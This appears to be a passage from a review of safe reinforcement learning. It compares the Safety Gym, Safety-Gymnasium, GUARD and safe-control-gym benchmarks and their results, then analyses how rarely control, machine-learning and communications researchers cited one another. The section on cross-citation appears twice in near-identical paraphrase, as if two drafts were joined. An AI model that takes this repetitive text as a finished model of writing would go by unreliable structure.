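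Roboticists put more weight on hardware tests, which include friction, delays and sensor noise without anyone having to model them. But hardware trials are few. The drone that Berkenkamp and colleagues tuned flew 30 trials without falling below its safety threshold. If the trials had been independent, a method that failed in 9.5 percent of trials would still have had a 5 percent chance of the same record.

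Communications engineers simulate traffic and radio channels, and compare the learner with rules that operators already use. On a small link, a better comparison is sometimes possible. Brown and colleagues had a formula for overload, so they could check their learner against one that knew the correct limits from the start. This is hard to do for a simulated robot, because nobody knows its best safe policy. Nobody can rank the communications methods from the published figures either, because Brown and colleagues tested theirs on a single link, Yu and colleagues on 19 mobile cells, and Salodkar and colleagues on a broadband base station.

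Machine-learning researchers get round this with benchmark suites, which anyone can download and run.

### Safety Gym

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) introduced OpenAI's Safety Gym because papers on safe exploration all used different environments, so their results could not be compared. The suite has three simulated robots: a point that turns and drives, a small car, and a four-legged robot called Doggo. Each has to reach a series of goals, press a series of buttons or push a box to a target. Every combination of robot and task comes at three levels. Level 0 has no dangers and is for debugging, so 18 environments have constraints.

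The dangers are hazardous patches of floor, fragile vases, pillars, wrong buttons, and moving objects called gremlins. Their layout changes at random in every episode, so a robot cannot memorise a safe route. The robot earns reward for progress on its task and incurs a separate cost of 1 for each step on which it does something unsafe. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, and the experiments limited the average total cost per episode to 25, which allows unsafe behaviour on an average of 2.5 percent of steps.

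Ray and colleagues score the final policy's reward and cost, and also the cost rate, which is the total cost during training divided by the number of steps. A budget of 25 per episode corresponds to a cost rate of 0.025. The point and the car trained for 10 million steps, so a run that exactly met this target would include 250,000 unsafe steps. Doggo trained ten times as long, so its figure would be 2.5 million. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that a standard model-free learner that stores no past experience has to keep having accidents to learn from them.

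The cost rate also doesn't show whether unsafe steps are clustered or spread out. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, compare two paths with similar total costs, one with eight unsafe steps in a row and one with at most three in a row. They propose measuring the longest run of unsafe steps as a share of the episode. In an episode of 50 steps, the two paths would score 0.16 and 0.06. This measure makes sense for a robot that overheats if it stays too long in a hazardous area, but less sense for one that breaks a vase on first contact.

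### The argument for constraints

Ray and colleagues wanted constraints to replace penalties in the reward as the standard way of stating safety requirements. Their first reason is that a designer cannot work out from a safety requirement which penalty will produce it, a problem Brown and colleagues had already encountered in their work on telephone calls. The second is that a fixed penalty does not keep the robot within its limits during training, even if it leads to a safe final policy. They add that more safety usually stops being useful beyond some point, which a constraint's threshold expresses directly.

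The second reason is weaker than it seems, because a Lagrange multiplier that starts low also lets the robot exceed its budget early in training.

Some researchers object that constraints only move the difficulty to the cost function, which somebody still has to write and where a mistake can be as harmful as one in the reward. Ray and colleagues reply that methods for learning rewards from human judgments can also learn costs. They also conjecture that costs carry over better between tasks, since a rule against hitting people applies whatever the robot is building. Neither reply shows that a learned cost function would be correct, though the second suggests that one checked for a single task might be reused in others.

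### The 2019 results

The experiments compared two standard algorithms that ignore cost, PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) and TRPO (Trust Region Policy Optimization), with versions of both that add a Lagrange multiplier, and with CPO, the method that computes a constrained step at every update. The figures are averages over the 18 environments, with three runs in each and PPO set to 1:

| Method | Reward | Cost above the budget | Cost rate in training |
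|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| PPO with multiplier | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO with multiplier | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

As an example of what the middle column means, suppose PPO ends with a cost of 125 per episode, 100 over budget. At the average rates, CPO would end at about 84 and TRPO with a multiplier at about 27. Ray and colleagues rank any policy that breaks the constraint below every policy that keeps it, so CPO ranks below TRPO with a multiplier despite earning more than twice as much reward.

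They found this surprising because it contradicts Achiam's own 2017 paper on CPO. They attributed it to approximation errors in CPO, on tasks they think are harder than the earlier paper's. But they left out a learned predictor of failures that the 2017 version of CPO had used, and they tuned each method by hand.

The multiplier methods were safer but earned much less reward. On Doggo, PPO with a multiplier earned 0 percent of plain PPO's reward, and TRPO with a multiplier earned 5 percent. CPO earned 55 percent but exceeded the cost limit by more than plain PPO, which was not constrained by it. Plain PPO could make Doggo walk, and the multiplier methods could keep the simpler robots roughly within the limit, but no method in the comparison made Doggo walk while keeping it within the limit. A low cost on this benchmark can simply mean that the robot hardly moves towards its goal.

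### What the successors changed

Safety Gym connected to its physics engine through software that lost support after 2021. In *Safety-Gymnasium*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) rebuilt Safety Gym and added more robots, a pair of robotic hands, and tasks that involve camera images, several agents, or running under a speed limit. They tested 16 algorithms in 54 environments.

On the running tasks, PPO with a multiplier cut costs by 98 percent compared with plain PPO and lost 45 percent of the reward. The navigation tasks, with their random layouts, separated the methods far more. Counting from Ji and colleagues' results gives this picture:

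| Method | Navigation tasks within the limit (of 20) | Running tasks within the limit (of 6) | Average navigation reward (PPO = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with multiplier | 14 | 5 | 0.36 |
| PPO with PID multiplier | 9 | 6 | 0.30 |
| CPO | 8 | 6 | 0.67 |
| TRPO with multiplier | 8 | 4 | 0.64 |

So CPO no longer looks clearly worse than multiplier methods as a group. Results for the PID multiplier are also mixed. Ji and colleagues found that policies trained with it were far above the limit for less of their training than those trained with the ordinary multiplier, but the final policies stayed within the limit in fewer navigation tasks.

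Some of the difference between studies comes from the code. Ji and colleagues ran three implementations of CPO on the same four navigation tasks. On the task where a car has to press buttons, CPO's cost was 1.75 times the limit in their own implementation and 3.65 times in OpenAI's. CPO exceeded the limit on all four tasks in every implementation, and TRPO with a multiplier always had a lower cost than CPO in the same code. The 2019 ranking therefore holds on these tasks, but the size of the gap depends on the implementation.

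*GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023) makes the dangers harder to avoid. It adds robot arms, a drone, and "ghosts" that chase the robot, and includes 72 combinations of robot, task and danger. Even with the cost limit set to zero, CPO and the multiplier methods rarely reached zero violations.

GUARD also includes Dalal and colleagues' safety layer, which uses a learned linear model to correct actions one step ahead. In their overview, Zhao and colleagues report that methods using such corrections had lower costs than the others, but in their closer comparison on four test suites, these methods ranked last for safety. The results seem to depend on the robot. The linear model worked well for the drone and a three-jointed arm, but poorly for a four-legged robot whose motion is much less linear. These methods also ran without any constraint for the first third of training, to collect data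 for the correction.

### Scores in 2025 and 2026

The best recent results have zero or close to zero safety violations. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) combines a learner with a safety filter on two Safety-Gymnasium tasks, reaching goals and running in a circle. With a filter that checks actions by rolling the system forward, the learner had no violations during training and earned at least as much reward as CPO and an unconstrained learner. Some violations remained when the filter relied on a learned value instead. Reaching zero violations thus depended on being able to predict what follows an action, and CPO works without such predictions.

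*A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents JointSAC, which was tested in 11 environments, including some running tasks with a speed limit. Its average cost was at most 0.03 per test run in each environment, over 1,500 runs with a cost limit of zero. These runs tested the finished policy, so they do not show how many violations the robot needed to learn it.

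Older methods still rank near the top in some recent tests. *CRAX* (2026), a faster benchmark with eight environments, allows a cost of up to 25. PPO with a multiplier, a baseline from 2019, was the only method tested that stayed within every limit on the benchmark's Levels 2 and 3. On the goal and button tasks of Safety-Gymnasium, *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that PCPO, a variant of CPO, earned more reward than the paper's own method but exceeded the cost limit of 25.

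These scores can't be combined into one ranking because the tasks and limits differ. The suites also suit some definitions of safety better than others, so a method built for one kind of constraint is sometimes scored on another. *SB-TRPO* (2025) aims at hard constraints but is tested on Safety-Gymnasium. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the suite was designed for total budgets, whereas its own method limits each step. It converts a budget d into a limit of d(1 − γ) per step, so with a discount factor γ of 0.99, a budget of 25 becomes 0.25.

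### A suite for both communities

Safety Gym supplies no equations for its robots, so a control engineer who wants to use model predictive control there must first derive a model of each one. Yuan, Hall and colleagues (2021), from the Toronto group behind Brunke and colleagues' review, built *safe-control-gym* to solve this problem. It keeps the programming interface that reinforcement-learning researchers already used and adds the equations of motion, the cost function and the constraints in symbolic form. Users can also inject noise, push the robot, or change its mass without giving the controller the new value. For this reason, *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) considers the suite possibly better suited than Safety Gym to research on moving from simulation to real robots.

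The systems are much simpler than Doggo. One is a cart that balances a pole. The others are a drone that can only move up and down, and a drone that moves in a vertical plane and has six state variables.

In one of several demonstrations with the suite, Brunke and colleagues used a predictive controller to stabilise the drone within position limits. The controller's model overstated the drone's mass and moment of inertia by 50%, and a Gaussian process learned the correction from 80 seconds of data. A linear controller using only the wrong model soon crossed the limit, while the learning controller stayed clear of it. In another demonstration, three reinforcement learners balanced the pole while keeping the cart within bounds. Plain PPO broke the bounds most often, a version with a penalty near the edge broke them less often, and a version with Dalal and colleagues' safety layer broke them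 least often. Each learner used more than nine hours of simulated time.

Nine hours is about 400 times as long as 80 seconds, but the controller and the learners ran on different machines. The predictive controller also started with equations of the right form and had to learn only the errors in them, while the reinforcement learners had to learn from scratch that pushing the cart left tips the pole right. Brunke and colleagues say they did not intend to show that one approach is superior.

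Yuan and colleagues made a fairer comparison by running the predictive controller, PPO and another standard learner, SAC (Soft Actor-Critic), on the same two tasks. Before learning anything, the predictive controller performed as well as the other two did after roughly 1,000 seconds of data. It reached its best performance with about a tenth of their data or less. Given enough time, PPO and SAC did about as well as the predictive controller at balancing the pole, and PPO also caught up at steering the drone along a path. Yuan and colleagues attribute most of the gap to the model that the predictive controller started with.

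The results for safety were similar. On the cart, the predictive controller and a control barrier function with a learned correction reduced violations with far fewer examples than PPO with a safety layer. After training, all three rarely broke the limits, and at about the same rate. When the drone had to follow a path that lay partly outside its permitted area, the predictive controller stayed inside by following the path less accurately, but PPO with the safety layer struggled to balance the two demands.

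Controllers with a model were also more robust to changes in the pole's length, perhaps because even a wrong model applies to similar systems. They had no clear advantage when Yuan and colleagues added noise to the motor command. A learner trained against an adversary that disturbed its commands performed well under that noise but was less robust to a change in the pole, so a single score for robustness would have been misleading.

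A fairer comparison would give every method the same prior knowledge. PPO could first train in a simulator built from the wrong model, and data would be counted only after it moved to the true system. The suite has what this test needs. Other studies with these systems have instead compared learning methods with one another. *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning for Safe Robotics* tests model-free methods for constraint satisfaction, robustness and transfer. In *Evaluating Model-Free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-Critical Tasks*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues test five methods, all model-free, on a cart-pole, a drone and a Safety Gym task in their SafeRL-Kit.

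Safety Gym, Safety-Gymnasium, GUARD, SafeRL-Kit and safe-control-gym all simulate robots or vehicles. A telephone link would fit the Safety Gym format fairly easily, with revenue as the reward and a cost of 1 for each step of overload. Under Brown and colleagues' contract, the budget for 1,000 steps would be 1 instead of 25.

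## How little did the fields cite one another, and why?

Researchers who work across control and reinforcement learning have described a gap between the fields for years. In *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning*, Recht (2018) called the two communities "practically disjoint" and thought this was why they had developed such different methods for the same problems. He defined reinforcement learning as using past data to improve the future handling of a dynamical system, and remarked that a control engineer might say control theory already does this. In 2021, Brunke and colleagues hoped to help shrink the gap, and noted that recent surveys covered either the control side or the learning side. In 2026, Vernade and colleagues still found a significant gap, despite what they describe as decades of mutual influence.

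These authors all wrote to bridge the gap between the fields, so they had a reason to describe it as wide. Their descriptions also conflict somewhat, since two fields that have influenced each other for decades are not quite disjoint. They compare control with reinforcement learning and leave out communications engineering. Citations provide a partial check on these accounts.

### Counting journals and titles

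*Maps of random walks on complex networks reveal community structure* (2007) groups academic journals by their citations. Journals belong together if a reader following random citations from one journal to the next would tend to stay among them. The control theory group has 62 journals, including the *IEEE Transactions on Automatic Control*, *Automatica*, several robotics journals and, in third place, the *IEEE Transactions on Neural Networks*. It does not include *Machine Learning* or the *IEEE Journal on Selected Areas in Communications*.

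By this measure, control and robotics belonged to one community, and the main journals of the other two fields lay outside it. Altman and Shwartz published their adaptive controller for queues in a journal within that community, while Tong and Brown published their work on call admission outside it, in the two journals just named. But the map treats each journal as a whole, so it cannot isolate the papers on safe learning. It also largely omits conferences, where machine-learning researchers publish much of their work.

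*A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) counts 30 invited sessions on learning-based control at the Conference on Decision and Control from 2016 to 2025, with 182 papers from more than 100 institutions. It also reports that a growing share of papers at three control conferences had the word "learning" in their titles from 2010 to 2025.

This is good evidence that control engineers took up learning, but weak evidence of whose work they read. A control engineer can train a neural network without citing anything on safe exploration. The word "learning" in the title of a control paper is also ambiguous. It can refer to iterative learning control, in which a machine improves at a task by repeating it. Brunke and colleagues cite surveys of that technique from 2006 and 2007.

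### Six reference lists

Reading reference lists is cruder than using a citation database, but it shows which authors cited which papers on safe learning. Of the six lists below, four come from well-known works on safe reinforcement learning and two from wireless papers published in 2026. In *A Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Framework for Reliable Wireless Autonomy*, Ibrahim and Nordin (2026) schedule transmissions from 30 simulated devices and block combinations that would interfere with one another. Peng and colleagues use Lagrange multipliers to allocate spectrum and power.

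The table shows whether each list includes Altman's theory of CMDPs, anything by Borkar, the call-admission work of Tong and Brown, the Lyapunov method of Perkins and Barto, or reachability analysis:

| List | References | Altman | Borkar | Tong and Brown | Perkins and Barto | Reachability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| García and Fernández, 2015 | about 120 | 1992 report | three papers on risk | no | no | no |
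| Achiam and colleagues, 2017 | 27 | 1999 book | no | no | no | no |
| Ray and colleagues, 2019 | 58 | 1999 book | no | no | no | one paper |
| Brunke and colleagues, 2021 | 156 | 1999 book | no | no | no | seven papers |
| Ibrahim and Nordin, 2026 | 20 | no | no | no | no | no |
| Peng and colleagues, 2026 | 26 | no | no | no | no | no |

None of the six cites Tong and Brown or Perkins and Barto, but they differ a good deal in how much control theory they cite. García and Fernández cite nine works from control journals and conferences, including two papers on risk by Coraluppi and Marcus, as well as a textbook on robust control. Achiam and colleagues' paper on CPO, published two years later, cites nothing from a control journal or conference.

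Ray and colleagues, who built Safety Gym, cite one paper on reachability but looked to system safety engineering for support. They cite NASA's safety requirements and a textbook on safety-critical systems to argue that engineers already think of safety as keeping a system away from hazards, which is easy to write as a constraint. Brunke and colleagues cover both control and machine learning thoroughly, but none of the 156 titles in their reference list is about a communication network.

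The citations in the wireless papers are the most surprising, because communications engineers had worked on constrained MDPs for decades and had helped to develop the theory. Altman wrote about its use in communications networks. Ibrahim and Nordin say that their work builds on this theory, but for background they cite machine-learning surveys, including those by García and Fernández and by Wachi and colleagues. Peng and colleagues also draw on another field, citing a 2025 review of safe reinforcement learning for power systems to introduce constrained MDPs.

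Ibrahim and Nordin also check each proposed set of transmissions before it goes out and replace an unsafe set with a safe subset. They call this proof-carrying control and do not cite Alshiekh and colleagues, who call it a shield.

### What a missing reference can mean

Authors may leave out a paper they know because they think it irrelevant or have no room for it, so a missing citation does not prove that they had never heard of it. Ray and colleagues say they leave the older history to two earlier surveys because they chose to focus on deep neural networks. Brunke and colleagues limit their review to recent work on robot control, which is reason enough to omit research on a telephone link.

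How much an omission reveals also depends on the size of the literature. Brunke and colleagues estimate that work on safe reinforcement learning grew from tens of publications to over a thousand in the few years after García and Fernández's 2015 survey. Even if Brunke and colleagues had drawn all 156 of their references at random from 1,000 relevant papers, any given paper would have had only a 16 percent chance of inclusion. Omissions from the 2015 survey are more informative, because there was much less to read and García and Fernández called their survey comprehensive.

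Those omissions may also have spread to later papers. Achiam and colleagues refer readers to García and Fernández's survey for an overview, and all the later reference lists except that of Peng and colleagues cite it. Anyone who relied on the survey to find older work would have missed Tong and Brown, as well as Perkins and Barto.

Another explanation, unrelated to field boundaries, is that the missing papers were old. Of the 27 references in the CPO paper, 19 date from 2012 or later. Neither wireless paper cites anything published before 2015. Authors who cited so little older work would have left out Altman's book and the call-admission papers whichever field had produced them.

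A citation doesn't prove that a work had much influence. The CPO paper by Achiam and colleagues and the paper by Ray and colleagues both list Altman's 1999 book with the same wrong identifier, which belongs to a 1996 journal article. Joshua Achiam worked on both papers, so he probably reused the entry. The mistake is harmless, and the CPO paper does use the book, for the definition of a CMDP and as a guide to the theory. But a simple count gives that citation the same weight as one to a work that shaped the algorithm.

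Six hand-picked reference lists also cannot show how much cross-citation would be normal. If one relevant paper in twenty came from communications engineers, a random list of 27 references would include none of their papers about a quarter of the time. If the share were one in five, this would happen only about once in 400 times. A proper study would have to sort the papers on safe learning by field, then compare the citations between fields with the number expected by chance.

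### People who worked in more than one field

Several researchers connected the fields early. In 1992, Sutton, Barto and Williams wrote for control engineers, publishing *Reinforcement Learning is Direct Adaptive Optimal Control* in the *IEEE Control Systems Magazine*. "Direct" means that the learner adjusts its controller without first identifying a model of the system. Vernade and colleagues report that researchers soon connected temporal-difference learning, an early method for learning value functions, with adaptive control and approximate dynamic programming.

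Some researchers worked across these fields. Satinder Singh, a reinforcement-learning researcher, worked with Brown and Tong on the call-admission paper for the 1998 NeurIPS conference. Borkar wrote about constrained learning for control theorists and later helped design a scheduler for wireless base stations. Bertsekas, who came from control and optimisation, published a dictionary of terms for readers of the control and reinforcement-learning literatures. John Tsitsiklis, another control theorist, and Shie Mannor published a paper on the variance of rewards in MDPs at the 2011 International Conference on Machine Learning.

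More recently, Angela Schoellig worked with machine-learning researchers on SafeOpt's drone experiments and on learning with Lyapunov functions. She also co-wrote the review by Brunke and colleagues. She and Melanie Zeilinger, who developed the predictive safety filter with Wabersich, are both lead authors of the 2026 tutorial. Much of the contact between control and machine learning has therefore depended on fairly few people.

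García and Fernández's 2015 survey cites other work by these researchers but omits their papers most relevant to safety. It cites Singh for a paper on how fast a learner can find a good policy, but not for the one on call admission. It cites Sutton and Barto's textbook and two papers by Rosenstein and Barto, but not the one by Perkins and Barto. It includes three papers by Borkar on risk, but not his 2005 algorithm for constrained MDPs. Since García and Fernández knew of these researchers, the gaps cannot be explained simply by two communities being unaware of each other.

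### Journals and training

According to Vernade and colleagues, adaptive control grew out of practical needs in aerospace, manufacturing and process control, while reinforcement learning grew partly out of neural networks and attempts to imitate how the brain learns. Newcomers to the two fields therefore learned different examples and mathematics, and later read and published in different venues.

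This probably explains much of the separation between the fields. It doesn't explain why machine-learning researchers overlooked the call-admission work, which appeared at one of their own conferences and then in the journal *Machine Learning* in 2002. García and Fernández cite two other papers the journal published that year.

### What counts as a contribution

Control engineers expect a proof, while machine-learning researchers want a method that performs well on hard tasks with neural networks. This difference affects how Achiam and colleagues discuss earlier work. They set aside one method because it needs a lot of computation at each step, which makes it unsuitable for deep learning, and because it assumes that constraints have a simple linear form. They also point out that methods for high-dimensional CMDPs were lacking.

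By that standard, a learner with two tables for one telephone link is not a competitor, even if the paper introducing it had already explained why fixed penalties fail. A control theorist could just as easily pass over CPO because its guarantee is approximate. In both cases the researcher judges a paper by its method and may miss its findings about the problem.

### Different assumptions about models

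Control methods usually start from a model of the system, while model-free reinforcement learning works without one. In their overview of methods, Schoellig and colleagues list its guarantees as "none intrinsic".

Achiam and colleagues had a good reason not to cite work on reachability analysis, which is impractical for their humanoid with 102 state variables. But they also did not cite Tong and Brown, whose learner, like theirs, needed no model, so reliance on a model cannot explain that omission.

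### Search terms that do not match

García and Fernández looked for work on safety and risk. The call-admission papers have titles about admission control and quality of service, so a search for "safe" or "risk" would not find them. I think this is probably the best explanation for why García and Fernández left those papers out.

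## How little did the fields cite one another, and why?

Researchers who work between control and reinforcement learning have described a gap for years. In *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning*, Recht (2018) called the two communities "practically disjoint" and thought this was why they had developed such different methods for the same problems. He defined reinforcement learning as using past data to improve how a dynamical system is handled in future, and remarked that a control engineer might say control theory does exactly that. In 2021, Brunke and colleagues noted that recent surveys covered either control or learning, and hoped to help shrink the gap. Vernade and colleagues still found a significant gap in 2026, despite what they described as decades of mutual influence.

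These authors were all writing to bridge the gap, so they had a reason to describe it as wide. They also disagree somewhat, since two fields that have influenced each other for decades are not quite disjoint. They compare only control and reinforcement learning, leaving out communications engineering. We can partly check their claims against citations.

### Counting journals and titles

*Maps of random walks on complex networks reveal community structure* (2007) sorts academic journals into groups within which a reader following citations at random would tend to stay. The control theory group has 62 journals, including the *IEEE Transactions on Automatic Control*, *Automatica*, several robotics journals and, in third place, the *IEEE Transactions on Neural Networks*. It does not include *Machine Learning* or the *IEEE Journal on Selected Areas in Communications*.

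By this measure, control and robotics belonged to one community, and leading journals of the other two fields lay outside it. Altman and Shwartz published their adaptive controller for queues within that community, while Tong and Brown published their work on call admission in the two journals just named, both outside it. The map treats each journal as a whole, so it cannot isolate the papers on safe learning. It also largely omits conferences, where machine-learning researchers publish much of their work.

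Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026) give a more recent count in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*. From 2016 to 2025, the Conference on Decision and Control held 30 invited sessions on learning-based control, with 182 papers from more than 100 institutions. Schoellig and colleagues also found the word "learning" increasingly often in the titles of papers at three control conferences from 2010 to 2025.

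This is good evidence that control engineers took up learning, but weak evidence of whose work they read, since a control engineer can train a neural network without citing anything on safe exploration. The word "learning" in a control title can also refer to iterative learning control, in which a machine improves at a task by repeating it. Brunke and colleagues cite surveys of that technique from 2006 and 2007.

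### Six reference lists

Reading reference lists is cruder than analysing a citation database, but it shows which earlier papers on safe learning the later authors cited. Four of the six lists below come from well-known works on safe reinforcement learning, and two come from wireless papers published in 2026. In *A Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Framework for Reliable Wireless Autonomy*, Ibrahim and Nordin (2026) schedule transmissions from 30 simulated devices and block combinations that would interfere. Peng and colleagues use Lagrange multipliers to allocate spectrum and power.

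The table shows whether each list includes Altman's theory of CMDPs, anything by Borkar, the call-admission work of Tong and Brown, the Lyapunov method of Perkins and Barto, or reachability analysis:

| List | References | Altman | Borkar | Tong and Brown | Perkins and Barto | Reachability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| García and Fernández, 2015 | about 120 | 1992 report | three papers on risk | no | no | no |
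| Achiam and colleagues, 2017 | 27 | 1999 book | no | no | no | no |
| Ray and colleagues, 2019 | 58 | 1999 book | no | no | no | one paper |
| Brunke and colleagues, 2021 | 156 | 1999 book | no | no | no | seven papers |
| Ibrahim and Nordin, 2026 | 20 | no | no | no | no | no |
| Peng and colleagues, 2026 | 26 | no | no | no | no | no |

None of the six cites Tong and Brown or Perkins and Barto, but their reference lists otherwise differ a good deal. García and Fernández cited nine works from control journals and conferences, including two papers on risk by Coraluppi and Marcus. They also cited a textbook on robust control. Two years later, Achiam and colleagues cited nothing from a control journal or conference in their paper on CPO.

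Ray and colleagues, who built Safety Gym, cite one paper on reachability but look to system safety engineering for support. They cite NASA's safety requirements and a textbook on safety-critical systems to argue that engineers already think of safety as keeping a system away from hazards, which is easy to write as a constraint. Brunke and colleagues cover both control and machine learning thoroughly, but none of the 156 titles they cite is about a communication network.

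The wireless papers' citations are the most surprising, because communications engineers had helped to develop the theory of constrained MDPs. Altman wrote about its use in communications networks. Ibrahim and Nordin say that their work builds on this theory, but for background they cite machine-learning surveys, including those by García and Fernández and by Wachi and colleagues. Peng and colleagues introduce constrained MDPs with a 2025 review of safe reinforcement learning for power systems. Both papers cite other fields for an idea that communications engineers had worked on for decades.

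Ibrahim and Nordin also check each proposed set of transmissions before it goes out and replace an unsafe set with a safe subset. They call this proof-carrying control and do not cite Alshiekh and colleagues, who call it a shield.

### What a missing reference can mean

Authors who don't cite a paper may still have known about it and thought it irrelevant, or had no room for it. Ray and colleagues say they leave the older history to two earlier surveys because they focus on deep neural networks. Brunke and colleagues limit their review to recent work on robot control, which is reason enough to leave out work on a telephone link.

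Brunke and colleagues' review may also have omitted papers because the literature was so large. They estimate that work on safe reinforcement learning grew from tens of publications to over a thousand in the few years after García and Fernández's 2015 survey. Even if all 156 of the review's references had been drawn at random from 1,000 relevant papers, any given paper would have had only a 16 percent chance of inclusion. Omissions from the 2015 survey are more informative, because there was much less to read and García and Fernández called their survey comprehensive.

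Those omissions may also have spread to later papers. Achiam and colleagues refer readers to García and Fernández's survey for an overview of the subject, and all the later reference lists except that of Peng and colleagues include it. Anyone who relied on the survey to find older work would have missed the papers by Tong and Brown and by Perkins and Barto.

The missing papers may also have gone uncited because of their age rather than their field. Of the 27 references in the CPO paper, 19 date from 2012 or later. Neither wireless paper cites anything published before 2015. These papers cite so little older work that Altman's book and the call-admission papers would probably be missing from their references whichever field had produced them.

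A citation doesn't prove that a work had much influence. The CPO paper by Achiam and colleagues and the paper by Ray and colleagues both list Altman's 1999 book with the same wrong identifier, which belongs to a 1996 journal article. Joshua Achiam worked on both papers, so he probably reused the entry. The CPO paper does use the book, as its source for the definition of a CMDP and as a guide to the theory. But a simple count gives that citation the same weight as a citation of a work that shaped the algorithm.

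Six hand-picked lists also cannot show how much cross-citation would be normal. If one relevant paper in twenty came from communications engineers, a list of 27 references picked at random would include none of their papers about a quarter of the time. If one in five did, only about one list in 400 would include none. A proper study would sort the papers on safe learning by field, then compare the citations between fields with the number expected by chance.

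### People who worked in more than one field

Several researchers linked reinforcement learning to control theory early. In 1992, Sutton, Barto and Williams addressed control engineers in *Reinforcement Learning is Direct Adaptive Optimal Control*, published in the *IEEE Control Systems Magazine*. "Direct" means that the learner adjusts its controller without first identifying a model of the system. Vernade and colleagues report that researchers soon connected temporal-difference learning, an early method for learning value functions, with adaptive control and approximate dynamic programming.

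Satinder Singh, a reinforcement-learning researcher, wrote the call-admission paper with Brown and Tong for the 1998 NeurIPS conference. Borkar wrote about constrained learning for control theorists and later helped design a scheduler for wireless base stations. Bertsekas, who came from control and optimisation, published a dictionary for readers of both literatures. John Tsitsiklis, another control theorist, published a paper with Shie Mannor on the variance of rewards in MDPs at the 2011 International Conference on Machine Learning.

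More recently, Angela Schoellig worked with machine-learning researchers on SafeOpt's drone experiments and on learning with Lyapunov functions. She also co-wrote the review by Brunke and colleagues. She and Melanie Zeilinger, who developed the predictive safety filter with Wabersich, are both lead authors of the 2026 tutorial on learning-based control. The same few researchers contributed to much of the work that joins control and machine learning.

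A lack of contact between communities cannot by itself explain why García and Fernández's survey omits some early papers, because it cites other work by the same researchers. It cites Singh for a paper on how fast a learner can find a good policy, but not for the one on call admission. It cites Sutton and Barto's textbook and two papers by Rosenstein and Barto, but not the one by Perkins and Barto. It also cites three papers by Borkar on risk, but not his 2005 algorithm for constrained MDPs.

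### Why the separation lasted

According to Vernade and colleagues, adaptive control grew out of practical needs in aerospace, manufacturing and process control, while reinforcement learning grew partly out of neural networks and attempts to imitate how the brain learns. Newcomers to each field therefore probably met different examples and different mathematics, and later read and published in different places. These differences may explain much of the separation between the fields, but not why machine-learning researchers overlooked the call-admission work, which appeared at one of their own conferences and then in *Machine Learning* in 2002. García and Fernández cite two other papers that the journal published that year.

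Researchers also disagree about what counts as a contribution. Control engineers expect a proof, whereas machine-learning researchers often look for a method that does well on hard tasks with neural networks. Achiam and colleagues set aside one earlier method because its inner calculation takes too much computation for deep learning and because it assumes constraints of a simple linear form. They also note that high-dimensional CMDPs lacked methods. By that standard, a learner with two tables for one telephone link is not a competitor, even if the paper describing it had already explained why fixed penalties fail. A control theorist could equally pass over CPO because its guarantee is approximate.

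Different assumptions about models had a similar effect. Schoellig and colleagues' overview of methods lists the guarantees of model-free reinforcement learning as "none intrinsic", which gives control engineers little to build on. Achiam and colleagues had a good reason to leave out reachability analysis, which is impractical for their humanoid with 102 state variables, but that reason did not apply to Tong and Brown, whose learner also needed no model.

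García and Fernández most likely missed the call-admission papers because they searched for work on safety and risk, while the titles of those papers refer to admission control and quality of service. Their omissions of Perkins and Barto's paper and Borkar's 2005 paper look like simple oversights, because Perkins and Barto's title contains "safe reinforcement learning" and Borkar's contains "constrained", a word García and Fernández use for one of their own categories.

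Matching terms can also mislead. In wireless engineering, "power control" means adjusting the strength of a transmission. Ibrahim and Nordin cite a paper as an example of power control in wireless systems, but it is about controlling the voltage of an electricity grid with solar panels and wind turbines.

The sociologist Robert Merton argued in the 1960s that it is normal for several people to discover the same thing independently, so finding the same multiplier update in several fields is weak evidence that they were unusually isolated. The information scientist Don Swanson used the term "undiscovered public knowledge" for conclusions that could be drawn from published work but that nobody had yet put together. In 1986 he pointed out that one set of medical papers described how fish oil affects the blood, while another described blood abnormalities in Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder.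 Together they suggested a treatment, but hardly anyone had read both. Wei and colleagues made this kind of connection in 2021 by combining two methods that had been in print for years, using a virtual queue to control Q-learning.

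## What did the separation cost, and what did it gain?

Overlooking an earlier result is a loss only if the result was available, applied to the later problem, and would have led to a better method or saved work.

### One reward or two

In 1998 Brown and colleagues argued against including a network's overload in the reward, and in 2019 Ray and colleagues made a similar argument about a robot's accidents. Ray and colleagues do not cite the earlier paper, although it was available and had appeared at a leading machine-learning conference.

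The two arguments look similar but concern different limits. Brown and colleagues set a limit on every state, and a single right penalty may not exist for that. Ray and colleagues limited an episode's expected total cost. For a single limit of this kind, a right penalty does exist, although the policy may also have to randomise. Ray and colleagues therefore make the weaker claim that a designer cannot work out the penalty before training.

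The Safety Gym paper also describes how a robot may learn nothing if the penalty is too high, whereas on the telephone link too high a penalty still left the learner some calls to earn revenue from. Safety Gym avoids the 1998 difficulty of recognising a violation from a single step, because the simulator reports every unsafe contact.

The main addition in 2019 was the requirement that a learner be safe during training, which the call-admission learner was not. Ray and colleagues also considered more alternatives. They rejected Moldovan and Abbeel's rule that a learner must always be able to return, because it forbids good irreversible actions as well as bad ones. They preferred constraints to learning with several objectives, which has no standard equivalent of a constraint's threshold. The telephone contract already had such a threshold, although Brown and colleagues called their problem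 "multi-criteria".

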